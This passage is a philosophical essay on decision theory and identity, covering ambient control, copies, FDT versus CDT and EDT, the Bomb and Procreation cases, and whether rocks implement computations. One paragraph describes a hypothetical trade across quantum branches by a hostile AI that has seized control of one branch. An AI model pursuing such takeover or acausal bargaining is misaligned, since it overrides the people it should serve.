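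The objector can still distinguish the arm from P, because nerve signals run from your brain to your arm and nothing runs from your brain to P. That would satisfy a causal decision theorist. But this is a new argument against your control of P. It rests on the lack of a causal path, and would apply even if no computation settled your behaviour.

There is a better argument for the objector's conclusion. Suppose someone in a distant galaxy builds a machine that runs P, and it prints entry 88 the day before the mathematician's breakfast. The entry and the breakfast match. If the link between them gives the mathematician control over the entry, it should also give the machine control over the breakfast. We can't rule this out by saying the machine makes no choice, because it had to go through the same deliberation to print the entry.

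The link between two physical runs is the same in both directions, whereas a nerve signal to the arm travels only one way. So someone who identifies with the physical mathematician can either accept that the mathematician and the machine control each other, or say that the computation controls both and neither controls the other. The second option is close to what the objector had in mind.

### Does controlling a place mean living there?

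The objector also inferred "you inhabit P" from "you control P", but control alone does not justify this inference. Nesov said that the mathematical structures a person controls do not have to contain that person. He gave the example of a game in which you can control the other player's decisions without literally being inside their head. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, your choice settles whether the opaque box contains a million dollars, but you are not in the box.

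A stricter test would be whether a place contains your computation. In an online discussion of consciousness and ethics, Jessica Taylor suggested that a physical system embeds a computation if and only if the system would behave differently if the computation had turned out differently. This rule addresses the worry that the same physical system might be interpreted as simulating a sleepy cat's brain or as simulating immense suffering, with no principled way to choose between them. Under the rule, if the system would behave the same way whatever the cat's brain computed, it does not embed the cat's computation.

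By this rule, the machine that prints P's log embeds the mathematician's choice, which seems right. But the lamp seems to pass too, and so does the opaque box, because it would have been empty if your decision had been different. The rule tests whether one thing depends on another, and the defender holds that control consists of this kind of dependence. So we can't use it to tell which of the places you control are also places where you are.

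The log differs from the box in that P carries out the deliberation itself, step by step. If program 3 also simulates a kitchen, a body and the taste of eggs, its simulated mathematician has as much reason to say "I live here" as any other mathematician. The objector's conclusion is then plausible, but only because the computation takes place there, not because the decision settles something there. If a predictor found a short proof that you will one-box, you would control the contents of the box even though the predictor never ran your computation.

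P is an abstract program, and entry 88 has a definite content whether or not a machine ever prints it. If no such machine exists, you live in P only if a computation that nobody runs can have inhabitants. One reader who commented on *What value extra copies?* was tentatively convinced that "existence is what mathematical possibility feels like from the inside". For this reader, making an identical copy that never interacts with you is the same as doing nothing, presumably because the copy's life is mathematically possible anyway. This reader could accept that we all already live in P. Another commenter thought that things one can't interact with don't exist, and so would deny that there is any P to live in.

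The first half of the dilemma is therefore weaker than it looks. Someone who identifies with the computation can accept being in several places if the computation runs in each of them, without claiming to be everywhere the decision makes a difference. Soares later argued that all of one's copies are oneself, which has much the same consequence.

### Do you control whether your open eyes are odd or even in number?

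In the discussion where Nesov made these remarks, a participant objected to the word "control". The number of your open eyes is odd when you wink and even otherwise. This parity is a function of you, but the participant would not say that you control it, because it is abstract. The participant would, however, be comfortable saying that you controlled a lamp that lit up whenever the number was odd.

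Another commenter doubted that the parity was any more abstract than the fact that your eyes are open, since both are about equally far from the underlying physics. Whether a lamp is on is fairly abstract too. The commenter seems right, because if you control whether each of your eyes is open, you presumably also control whether the number of open eyes is odd.

Nesov replied that decision theory uses the notion of control to present the consequences of your possible decisions, so that you can evaluate them by your preference. If a person can value mathematical abstractions, the notion has to cover control over abstractions. You then control the parity of the number of eyes you have open, but most people have no reason to care about it.

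This definition also makes the machine in the distant galaxy less puzzling. The mathematician and the machine go through the same deliberation about the same consequences, including the breakfast and the printed entry. Each controls what happens in both places in Nesov's sense, which doesn't require one thing to push another.

The participant allowed that people may use words as they please, but worried that our choice of words could affect what we do. An action sounds important if we describe it as controlling something as real as the laptop in front of you, but pointless if we say that some nonexistent abstraction happens to be a function of you, as infinitely many others are.

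The participant predicted that decision theories without a notion of reality would multiply and conflict, with tiny differences in framing leading people to act in completely different ways. Nesov thought a "real world" was a useless notion in foundational work on decisions, because we can't assume in advance what preferences are about. He even claimed that people care very slightly about how things go in Middle-earth, although it doesn't exist. His definition specifies what an agent should evaluate using its preferences, but preferences that evolved around physical objects may not be clear about all of it.

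### Is the dispute only verbal?

The objector in the poll thread conceded that the disagreement might be "only a 'semantic quibble'". The two readers agreed about what the mathematician eats, what the tape records and why these match. No observation could show that either of them was right about "you", but they might still disagree about what to do.

Suppose you work out that someone in a world with no causal connection to yours is running your computation. That instance will lose $1,000 unless the computation outputs "pay". If it does, you will also pay $400 here, and your world gets nothing in return. Assume you know which instance you are. If you are the computation, paying costs you $400 and refusing costs you $1,000. If you are the physical person here, refusing costs you nothing, although someone exactly like you loses $1,000. An entirely selfish agent would pay on the first view and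 refuse on the second, even though the physical facts are the same.

If you are unsure which view is right, you might compare expected losses. With 60% confidence that you are the computation, your expected loss from refusing is $600, so you would pay the $400. AlephNeil rejected this kind of calculation in a debate about whether a person would survive having their mind copied into a computer. For AlephNeil, principles of identity are more like definitions that people adopt than theorems or natural laws that evidence might confirm. If so, there is no fact about which you could be 60% confident.

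Nesov answered that adopting a definition usually has consequences, which make some definitions better than others. AlephNeil agreed that a definition can be useful or counterproductive but still saw no sense in giving it a probability of being correct. Nesov said he had not suggested averaging over definitions. He objected to treating any decision, including the choice of a definition, as if it could not be mistaken. So neither of them would accept the 60% calculation as a way to settle the $400 question. If AlephNeil is right, you have to decide whether you care about the other instance's loss, and your definition of "you" may only reflect that decision.

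Sharing a computation with your copies doesn't force you to care about them, either. In the comments on *MWI, copies and probability* (2010), his follow-up to the poll, Roko argued that people with updateless intuitions should care about their copies' welfare, since "updatelessly, you are a copy of yourself". wedrifid replied that all of his copies share his preferences about the universe, but that none of them has to value there being two of him.

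### Threats and trades between separate worlds

The payment example assumed that you can know what someone in a causally separate world will do. The objector doubted that ambient control brings us any closer to threatening such worlds or receiving threats and replies from them. The defender answered that people in both worlds could analyse P. P is simple enough for anyone to define, and its log includes the decisions made in each world (if both are computable). When people in one world act on a conclusion about the log, their actions may depend on decisions in the other world, and vice versa. Because nobody can work out everything about P, they often can't even rule out that a given program affects their conclusion.

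But this kind of dependence isn't enough for a threat. A threat needs one consequence for complying and another for refusing, and you have to be able to find out what they are. The log contains every demand that a program could make, along with the opposite demand, so you would also need a reason to attend to one of them and ignore the rest. The defender showed how two separate worlds could depend on each other, but not how anyone in them could bargain, so the objector's doubt stands.

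In a separate online discussion, a commenter described a trade that an AI could make between branches of a quantum universe. A hostile AI has won control in one branch and wants to run some computation. It spares the people there and accepts a worse result, on condition that copies of those people who won in other branches run the computation for it. The commenter thought this would work only for an AI with a very specific kind of goal.

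To value this trade, the AI only has to want the computation done in the other branches. It does not have to think of itself as being there. Likewise, if the people it spares only want to survive, they do not have to think of the winners elsewhere as themselves. But if the AI wanted to be the one that finishes the computation, it would have to know whether a run in another branch counts as its own, and the trade could depend on the answer.

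## Must you be the computation to act on such links?

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an essay arguing that people can control things they have no causal contact with, including some past events. Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory (FDT) with Yudkowsky, sent him notes, which were published the next year with Carlsmith's replies. Both think that a program should cooperate with its exact copy and that a person facing Newcomb's predictor should take only the opaque box, but they disagree about who is in control in these cases.

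Carlsmith imagines a whiteboard in each of the two rooms that hold the identical programs. If you are one of the programs and want some words to appear on your copy's board, you only have to write them on your own. If someone offers you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you can't do it. Carlsmith first calls the copy your puppet, then adds that you are just as much the copy's puppet, and finally concludes that neither of you is a puppet, because each of you is free to write what it likes.

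Carlsmith argues in a similar way that you can control the past. Suppose the authorities copied you on Monday and you choose on Friday. Your state on Monday and the rules governing how it develops already determined what you would do. If you cooperate on Friday, it will always have been the case that this state leads to cooperation, and anyone who has kept a sealed copy of it since Monday can run it and check. Your choice doesn't change anything about Monday, but Carlsmith says you have controlled it, in the only sense in which anyone controls the future of a deterministic world. He still finds it magical that a person could write on a board light-years away.

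### Two rooms and no further fact

Soares thinks this kind of control seems magical because we assume that "you" refers to a single physical instance. Suppose two exact copies sit in identical rooms and keep seeing the same things. If you knew every physical fact, you would know what the body in each room is doing, but no further fact would tell you which body is you. Because the situation is symmetric, Soares concludes that both are you, and that when you act, you act in both rooms. They become different people only once they see different things.

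His analogy is a quantum coin that you have tossed and covered with your hand. He assumes that both results are real, so that when you look, you split into someone who saw heads and someone who saw tails. Before you look, it makes no sense to ask which of these two people you are, because they share a single past. You can only ask to what degree you will become each of them, even if the coin is biased 99.99999% towards heads.

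The two rooms are like the coin case in that nothing you can observe favours one candidate over the other, and no item in a complete physical description is labelled "you". But on Soares's account, before you look at the coin there is roughly one configuration that "you" could refer to, and the two candidates are future people. In the two rooms, both candidates already exist and have separate bodies, so a visitor could walk in on one and not the other.

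The missing fact may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If two carriages of a train are exactly alike, a passenger can't tell from a complete plan of the train which one is "here", but the word still refers to one carriage each time somebody uses it. "I" might work the same way, so that each copy refers to itself and speaks the truth when it says "I am only this one". The symmetry between the copies rules out one being you and the other an impostor, but it leaves open whether they are one person in two places or two people who can't tell which of the two they are.

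Soares presents his view as one of his most confident guesses. He accepts that the dispute could be about how we define "you". In that case, he would argue first that his concept is workable, and then that it is the best way to keep using the word when a person has several instances.

### The part of you that decides

Exact copies of a whole person are rare, and most logical links do not require them. Another party can match your choice between two buttons just by sharing your decision algorithm, the part of your reasoning that fixes the choice. They would also have to share your memories, your sense of humour and your thoughts from a moment ago to match your drawing on the whiteboard. Soares says that the decision algorithm is much smaller than your mind, and that it is the only part of you likely to have other instances in real life.

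Soares imagines that Omega, a common name for Newcomb's predictor, has a little sister called Omicron. She has worked through your decision algorithm and nothing else about you, so she can easily tell whether you will take one box but has no idea what you would draw. Soares therefore says that the box is full because the algorithm one-boxes, and he describes himself as a person wrapped around that algorithm. The algorithm controls whatever comes after each of its instances. Omicron's instance came before Soares made his choice, so the algorithm controls part of his past, but he does not.

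Soares uses an example with two calculators to make this less strange. Suppose you check on one of them whether 7 divides 1331 and bet on the answer. Later, Soares uses the other to find out whether 1331 is prime, which includes checking 7. Both calculations contain the same step, yet it would be odd to say that his longer calculation was responsible for your bet. He thinks it is just as odd to say that the whole person is responsible for Omicron's forecast.

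Soares's other example is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose he and Carlsmith play it on opposite sides of a room. Each recognises the game, does the same calculation, reasons a little about the other player and reaches the same conclusion. According to Soares, the shared calculation controls both choices, but neither man controls the other. They couldn't coordinate this way if each had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, because the drawings would depend on much that the two men don't share.

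Carlsmith asked Soares whether he controls the algorithm's output. Soares answered that the algorithm controls his output. He cannot make two-boxing pay more, or make his decision theory prefer what pays less. But he conceded that for people still torn between theories, "I" and "my algorithm" come close to meaning the same thing, because their personality and the arguments they have just heard affect what they choose.

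A reader of the notes pointed out that someone still undecided between decision theories might escape the link. Omicron may know what each theory recommends without being able to tell which one you will adopt. Her forecast then doesn't depend on how you settle that question, so it gives you no reason to adopt a one-boxing theory.

One of Soares's two steps, the symmetry argument, implies that you are larger than one body, since you are wherever your whole pattern is. The other is that the algorithm running through most real links is much smaller than you and shared by many other people. Soares still takes one box, so he acts on a link between two instances of an algorithm that he regards as only part of himself. On his own account, then, you do not have to be the computation to act on a link that runs through it.

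Carlsmith identifies with what he calls the "full-on self". If a squid-like person ten light-years away had the same decision algorithm, he would feel that he was controlling something else very far away. Soares would say that the algorithm governs them both. Carlsmith found this way of talking coherent and was not much attached to his own. Neither suggested that the choice between the two descriptions would change what anyone should do.

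### A twin in a different hat

Carlsmith also describes a case in which you and your twin are clearly different people. You wear a blue hat and want to build utopias, while your twin wears a red hat and wants to make paperclips because the authorities altered its values during the copying. You know which of the two you are. Carlsmith thinks you should still cooperate if your choices are closely enough correlated and the benefits of cooperating are large enough.

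With the payoffs of the identical-programs case, we can work out how close the correlation has to be. Let *p* be the probability that your twin cooperates given that you do, and *q* the probability that it cooperates given that you defect. A follower of EDT compares:

- Cooperate: *p* × $1,000,000
- Defect: $1,000 + *q* × $1,000,000

Cooperating is better whenever *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.001. For example, if *p* is 60% and *q* is 50%, cooperating is worth $600,000 and defecting $501,000. This calculation counts only the money that reaches the person in the blue hat. It does not assume that the twins run the same program or care about each other, and it does not depend on any claim about who anyone is.

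EDT gets this result by counting every correlation, and some correlations are poor guides to action. The case that worries Carlsmith most is a kind of blackmail. Termites would cost you $1,000,000, and you don't know whether your house has them. A reliable predictor finds out, and writes to you only if either you have termites or you will pay her $1,000 when you get the letter, but not both. Once the letter arrives, you can conclude that you have no termites if you pay and that you have them if you refuse, so EDT recommends paying.

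But paying doesn't affect whether a house has termites. Suppose that 1% of houses have them and the predictor is never wrong. People who would pay then lose an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. People who would refuse lose an average of $10,000, all from termite damage, and they get the letter only when they have termites. A good rule should apparently take account of the correlation with the twin but ignore the one with the termites.

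### Choosing an output

To tell such correlations apart, Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory had the agent choose as if it were setting the output of its computation in every instance, and FDT keeps this rule. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent think of its decision as the result of a mathematical function and ask which result would be best. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) contrasts this with asking which physical action would have the best results.

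MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, compares the three theories in a common notation. Each scores an act A by adding up its utility in every possible state of the world S, weighted by a probability. We can write the score as

EU(A) = Σ P(S ∗ A) × U(A, S)

where U(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S. The star stands for a symbol that differs from theory to theory:

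- EDT uses P(S | A), the probability of S given that you do A.
- CDT uses P(S \ A), which reflects what you can bring about by doing A.
- FDT uses P(S † A), the probability that S would hold if the algorithm you are running had the output A in this situation.

The dagger stands for subjunctive dependence, the relation between the two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* applies it to Newcomb's problem, where the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. The presence of termites doesn't depend on that procedure, so FDT holds their probability fixed and recommends refusing to pay.

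To calculate P(S † A) for an output that the algorithm doesn't really have, one must suppose a mathematical falsehood, like a different sum for 6288 and 1048. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, adds that someone who supposes this presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. They are then certain of some statements and also certain of the opposite of what follows from them, which violates a requirement on ordinary probabilities. A reader of MacAskill's critique answered that logical induction relaxes this requirement, but agreed that nobody has yet defined the suppositions FDT needs.

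FDT may also leave out correlations that a one-boxer would want to keep. MacAskill imagines a predictor who has noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, so she bases her predictions on nationality. She doesn't run anything like your algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, as it would against most people who can predict you slightly better than chance. The same reader was not sure that one-boxing is right against such a predictor. A follower of EDT who knows nothing more about the correlation would take one box.

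The rule doesn't require you to be the function. A driver doesn't have to be an engine to ask what would happen if the engine had a certain fault, and a person can ask what would follow if the function their brain carries out had a certain output. The utilities can also be entirely selfish. According to FDT, a program that cares only about money in its own room still does best if it cooperates with its copy.

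### A bomb in the left-hand box

In the twin case, the output that is best for the computation is also best for each body that carries it out. MacAskill's example Bomb is meant to be a case where they differ. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to see which box you would choose. She put the bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right, and nothing there otherwise. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

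CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends Left. To see why, let *B* be the sum of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. The expected losses are:

- Right: $100
- Left: 10⁻²⁴ × *B*

Left comes out ahead unless *B* is more than $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year.

MacAskill objects that these probabilities no longer apply, because you can see the bomb. He proposes a minimum standard for any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that if you know for certain what each option would give you, you should choose the one that gives you most. Someone who takes Left breaks this rule and knowingly acts against their own interests.

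Thinking of yourself as the computation does not by itself give you a reason to take Left. The actual world contains one last person and the remains of one old simulation. If you take Left, you burn, and no other instance in this world saves $100 as a result. Even someone who cared equally about every actual instance of their computation would have no reason to do it. The computation does very well by choosing Left if we consider every way things might have gone, but almost none of those cases happened. Counting them as a reason to take Left means judging the choice as UDT does, by what was best before you saw the boxes. A person can accept or reject that way of judging whatever they think they are.

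This assumes that you know you are not the simulation. Commenters on MacAskill's critique ask what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left-hand box, it presumably took that box. The bomb in front of you must then be a mistake, and UDT would also recommend Right. If it saw a bomb, you might be the simulation. Someone who cares only about what happens to this instance would then reason that the choice makes no difference if they are simulated, and that Right saves their life if they are real.

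UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". One commenter argued that UDT therefore forces an agent to be altruistic towards its copies. The commenter saw this as a problem for applying UDT to humans, who may well have such selfish values, but not for an AI, which need not be built with them. Another participant answered that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes. The first commenter agreed, but did not know how to show that choosing Right was a mistake for someone who had not in fact made that commitment.

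### Can the predictor rule out the fire?

Schwarz applies MacAskill's complaint to an everyday threat. A blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting what people will do, and you know that you will never be in such a position again. FDT recommends refusing, since people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

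Soares denies that a follower of a theory like FDT gives up a sure gain. His example is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in a desert without cash. A selfish driver who is good at predicting people will take the hitchhiker to the city only if he expects to be paid $10,000 on arrival. Once in the city, the hitchhiker could walk away without paying, so keeping the money looks like a guaranteed gain. According to Soares, the objector is imagining a passenger who reaches the city and does not pay, but an accurate driver would have left such a person to die in the desert. Imagining otherwise is like imagining that you defect while your exact copy cooperates.

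He also considers a problem in which you can choose a cookie or a blow to the head, and are told that you will choose the blow. The cookie seems better, but taking it would contradict the description of the problem. You can't tell whether to take it without knowing what happens to people who contradict the description. In the hitchhiker's case, we are told that they die in the desert.

Predictors make mistakes, so Soares splits each problem into a case where the prediction is accurate and a case where it isn't. He says the rival theories agree about how to combine the two cases, and everyone agrees about what to do if the driver's prediction is wrong. Any disagreement must therefore be about the accurate case, where walking away is impossible. (He calls this a theorem, but says he has only jotted down what looks like a proof.) Carlsmith suggested that the passenger at the cash machine could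 argue that walking away makes it true that they are in the inaccurate case, where walking away is fine. Soares replied that this treats the driver's accuracy as something the passenger controls.

If Bomb had a perfect predictor, this reply would be complete, since nobody could take Left and burn. But MacAskill's predictor has an error rate above zero, so someone could. Soares's reasoning explains why such a person would be extremely rare and why a policy of taking Left looks good in advance, but it doesn't make burning any better for that person. In the discussion of MacAskill's critique, a defender compared this person to a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one and then complains that it was a bad bet. The comparison is incomplete because the person looking at the bomb can still take the other box, whereas the gambler can't withdraw the bet after the dice have landed.

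The defender can answer that people who would take Right almost always end up paying $100, and that people who wouldn't almost never do. This is true, but it again appeals to cases other than the one at hand. Another defender of FDT calls Left the correct decision but expects to take Right if the situation ever arises, because the predictor's model will already have taken Right. Taking Right would save the person's life, but this defender only predicts that choice and doesn't recommend it.

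### Sharing an algorithm with your father

Schwarz's example Procreation links the choices of two people who differ in much more than their hats. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make your life miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. You would much rather exist miserably than not exist at all. If FDT recommended against having children, your father might well not have had you, so FDT recommends having the child.

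With some invented values, we can see how this works. Let a childless life be worth 100 to you, a miserable one 90 and never existing 0. If *d* is the probability that you would not exist had FDT recommended childlessness, FDT compares:

- Have a child: 90
- Remain childless: (1 − *d*) × 100

FDT recommends having a child whenever *d* is above 10%. CDT takes your existence for granted and recommends not having one, which leaves you with 100 instead of 90. As in Bomb, FDT gives weight to an outcome that you already know did not happen.

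You and your father have different bodies, memories and characters, and share at most a decision algorithm. If FDT's advice assumed that you are whatever runs your algorithm, you would have to be your father, and nobody in this debate thinks so. The advice is supposed to protect the existence of one particular son or daughter. So a physical person can follow FDT here for the sake of that same physical person, even if the attempt is misguided.

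A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the case is impossible if the links are perfect. Your father had you because his own father had faced the same choice, and so on back through the generations, so the chain would have to start with someone who had no such reason and therefore had no children. Schwarz answered that he had not meant the links to be perfect, and that he could see no statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in this case.

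One defender of FDT objected that the comparison is unfair because the father follows FDT whatever theory the child follows, so a child who follows CDT owes its existence to a parent who did not. The defender proposed a version in which both follow the same theory. Fathers who follow CDT then choose not to have children, so their children seldom exist to enjoy the better life, while followers of FDT exist and are miserable. On the values above, FDT does better whenever *d* is more than 10%. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of a long dispute with a defender, takes a different view of fairness, arguing that being rational is sometimes a disadvantage if the world is set up to give rational people worse payoffs. Two-boxers say the same about Newcomb's problem.

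### When identity changes the choice

Schwarz thinks we can build cooperative agents without FDT by changing what they care about. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prisoner who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own does better by staying silent if the clone is silent too, and no worse if the clone confesses. CDT then recommends silence, as long as she thinks the clone might stay silent. If the two programs with their buttons cared about each other's payoffs in the same way, the $1,000,000 each sends to the other room by cooperating would outweigh the $1,000 it keeps in its own room by defecting.

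Soares's claim that both copies are you would have the same effect. If you are in both rooms, both button presses are your act and both payments are yours. A causal decision theorist who believed this would compare $2,000,000 with $2,000 and cooperate. For a selfish program that faces its exact copy, the recommendations are:

| | You are only the machine in this room | You are in both rooms |
|---|---|---|
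| CDT | Defect | Cooperate |
| EDT | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FDT | Cooperate | Cooperate |

In this case, the symmetry argument therefore affects what to do only for followers of CDT who are facing exact copies. It gives them no reason to cooperate with the twin in the red hat, who is plainly someone else. To cooperate with that twin, they would have to care about the twin or change their decision rule.

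Agents that follow EDT or FDT cooperate in both columns because the same output is best for both rooms. When one instance has to pay $400 to save another from losing $1,000, their interests conflict. A selfish agent that knows which instance it is then has to decide whether the other's loss counts as its own, and none of the three rules settles this. The question doesn't arise in UDT, but only because UDT's utility function can't represent an answer.

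The calculators and the stag hunt concern which part of a person is responsible for a link, and the answer doesn't change the choice. Bomb and Procreation concern whether to give weight to outcomes that you can already see did not happen. You could decide either way, whether you are convinced that you are only a body or that you are a computation.

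## Which computation would you be?

If you are a computation, you still have to say which one, because a brain carries out a great many at once. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in *What Program Are You* (2009), in response to the advice to choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you implement. He pointed out that if you view the laws of physics as your program, you should choose as if you controlled every physical object, whereas if you count every distinct physical state as its own program, you should choose as if you controlled only the state you are in.

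One reader saw nothing wrong with people making different decisions because they see themselves differently. For example, one person might identify with the universe, while another denies being who they were five minutes ago. The reply was that this might do for a theory of how people behave, but a theory of how an agent should behave would then need a theory of how it should identify itself.

Another reader asked why Hanson's puzzle didn't apply to CDT. CDT compares the acts open to an agent, so something has to determine which acts those are. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, you could identify with both players, which would give you four options, one for each pair of moves, instead of two.

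With most opponents, a causal decision theorist can show by experiment that you can't choose among all four pairs of actions. The pair in which you defect and the other player cooperates is best for you, but if you try to choose it, the other player may not cooperate. Against an exact copy, the two mismatched pairs always fail and the two matching pairs always succeed, so neither copy can tell from what it observes that the other's button press is not its own act. To say that each copy has two options, a causal decision theorist first needs a view about what counts as part of the agent.

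A commenter in the same thread found a similar gap in James Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, in which the probabilities of what would happen under each act fall "as mana from heaven". The commenter partly excused the book because Judea Pearl had published a method for computing these probabilities only a year earlier. The commenter also thought that demanding a complete theory from the start stops people from making progress on parts of it.

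Hanson's extremes both come from treating physics as your program. In Dai's scheme, an agent has source code, S, and data, X. If S is the laws of physics, everything particular about you has to go into X. At one extreme, you choose the output only for your present X, which settles only what happens to things in exactly your state. At the other, you choose outputs for every possible X, which settles what everything does, including a falling stone. But someone deciding between two buttons is not choosing the laws that govern stones, and nothing about the stone follows from their decision. An AI's programmers separate its program from its data when they write S, but nobody has made that separation for a brain.

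### One choice at four levels

Forty players sit in separate rooms with two buttons each. "Give" costs the player who presses it $1,000 and sends $400 to each of the other thirty-nine. "Keep" does nothing. All the players are selfish, and you know which one you are. If *n* of the others press whatever you press, giving changes your own takings by

*n* × $400 − $1,000

because the remaining players do the same thing either way. You should give if at least three others are linked to you. How many are linked depends on how much of you the computation includes:

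- **Your whole physical state.** Nobody else matches you particle for particle, so *n* is 0.
- **Your whole mind.** One of the other players is a computer that runs a complete emulation of your mind and gives it the same experiences. *n* is 1.
- **Your decision algorithm.** Six strangers have different memories and characters but reason about this kind of problem exactly as you do. *n* is 7.
- **Your input-output function.** This is a bare table of your answers to every version of the game, whatever the costs and payments. Twenty more players would give the same answers by other routes. One follows a religious precept, and another reads the answers off a printed sheet. *n* is 27.

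The next table shows what you gain or lose by giving, for three different costs.

| Level | Linked players | Cost $300 | Cost $1,000 | Cost $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | 0 | −$300 | −$1,000 | −$5,000 |
| Mind | 1 | +$100 | −$600 | −$4,600 |
| Decision algorithm | 7 | +$2,500 | +$1,800 | −$2,200 |
| Input-output function | 27 | +$10,500 | +$9,800 | +$5,800 |

Each step down the table changes the recommended choice for one of these costs.

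FDT is officially a theory about the bottom row, since Levinstein and Soares define its links through implementations of the same mathematical function. That works for calculators that add by different methods, or for the differently written predictor in `world2()`, where the two results have to agree. But a table of answers doesn't distinguish agreement that depends on your reasoning from agreement by luck. The religious player may agree with you only by luck, and would then have gone on giving even if you had decided to keep. The printed sheet is linked to you if somebody compiled it by working through your reasoning, but not if they guessed.

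The top two rows leave out links that exist. Unless your finger slips, you can't press a different button while the algorithm in your head has the same result. If its result had been different, the six strangers would have pressed a different button too, even if you identify with every particle of your body. So you can count links without choosing a row, by asking whether each player's answer would have been different if yours had been. In this game, at least seven answers would have been different, and perhaps some of the other twenty.

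That question is hard to answer when the match is imperfect. *Research agenda*, a proposal for formalizing abstractions of computations, points out that an abstraction can drop details of a program's output as well as of how it works, for example by keeping only the output's five most significant digits. If the players had to name an exact sum to give, the strangers' sums might agree with yours only in the first digit. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) asks whether changing your algorithm would also change your brother's, an almost exact copy's, or, if you are an AI model, the next version's. The essay finds no way to answer this, because it is a question about what would happen to one mathematical function if another had an output it can't have.

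Schwarz asks why you must suppose a mathematical falsehood. You could instead suppose that you are the kind of agent who gives, which is an ordinary possibility because such agents exist. This avoids supposing something mathematically impossible, but you still need to know how many of the other players are the same kind of agent as you.

According to a participant in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Dai hoped to get the answer from conditional probabilities. You treat your own result as something you haven't yet computed, and ask how likely another player's result is given each result you might get. This can favor giving even when the players' results are only weakly linked. Suppose each of the 27 players is ten percentage points more likely to give if you do. Giving then brings you 27 × 0.1 × $400 = $1,080 on average, slightly more than it costs. You don't have to decide whether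 a brother's algorithm is the same as yours, but you do have to exclude correlations like the one between paying a blackmailer and having no termites.

### Does a rock run your computation?

All of this assumes there is a fact about which computations a physical thing carries out. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. John Searle claimed in 1990 that one could interpret the molecules in his wall as running WordStar, a word processor.

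Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument in detail. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. Imagine a rock that lies on a table from 12:00 to 12:07:

1. In seven one-minute steps, the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
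2. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep affecting it. Call the groups of states it passes through in each minute s₁ to s₇.
3. Define *a* as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and *b* as "s₂, s₄ or s₆".
4. The rock then goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, in step with the automaton.

The same method works for any automaton that takes no input and any object that never repeats a state. If a match like this were enough to count as running a computation, the rock would also be running your decision algorithm, and you would be choosing for the rock.

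Chalmers replied that an object has to do more than match one sequence. A rule that takes A to B applies however the machine got into A, whereas a slight change in the weather at 12:03 could have taken the rock from *a* to something other than *b*. An automaton also has rules for states that it doesn't enter on a particular run. If one of these rules takes C to D, an object that runs the automaton would have gone into D if it had been in C. Putnam's method doesn't match C to anything in the rock.

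Chalmers then showed how to overcome his own objections. Suppose the rock has a clock, meaning a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays at any setting you give it. When the dial is at 1, the successive clock states stand for A, B, A and so on. When it is at 2, they stand for C, D and whatever follows. The dial is actually at 1, but if it had been at 2, the rock would have gone from C to D as the rule requires. In this way, any object with a clock and a dial runs every automaton that takes no input. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock and marks on the rock as the dial.

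The constant programs that Nesov's agents control take no input either, so by this result nearly every rock would contain an instance of `agent()`. Chalmers avoids this conclusion by requiring more structure. In his final account, a state of the automaton has many components, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. A computer running `agent()` meets this condition, but a rock with a clock and a dial does not.

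Some philosophers deny that unrealized states can matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals Cannot Count*, argues only that any open system matches one run of a program on one input for a limited time. He concludes that nobody can explain feelings as the running of a program. Even if he is right about feelings, decisions are different, because someone who asks what would happen if they chose otherwise is asking about a run that doesn't occur. The rock that matches your deliberation would have gone through the same physical states if you had pressed the other button, so your choice doesn't determine anything about the rock.

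You could relabel the rock's states afterwards to fit the button you pressed, but that changes only the labels. *Caio Petroncini's Shortform* contrasts this with a computer chip, where the voltage in a given place counts as 0 or 1 according to a threshold fixed before any program runs. You have to know the computation already to read it from the rock, so a predictor with only the rock could never use it to fill the boxes.

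This handles the case of rocks, but a real computer may still run several computations at once. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, argues that in certain cases, a computer that can think of one number must also be thinking of every other number within some range, though the user interface shows only one.

### Two calculators and the American economy

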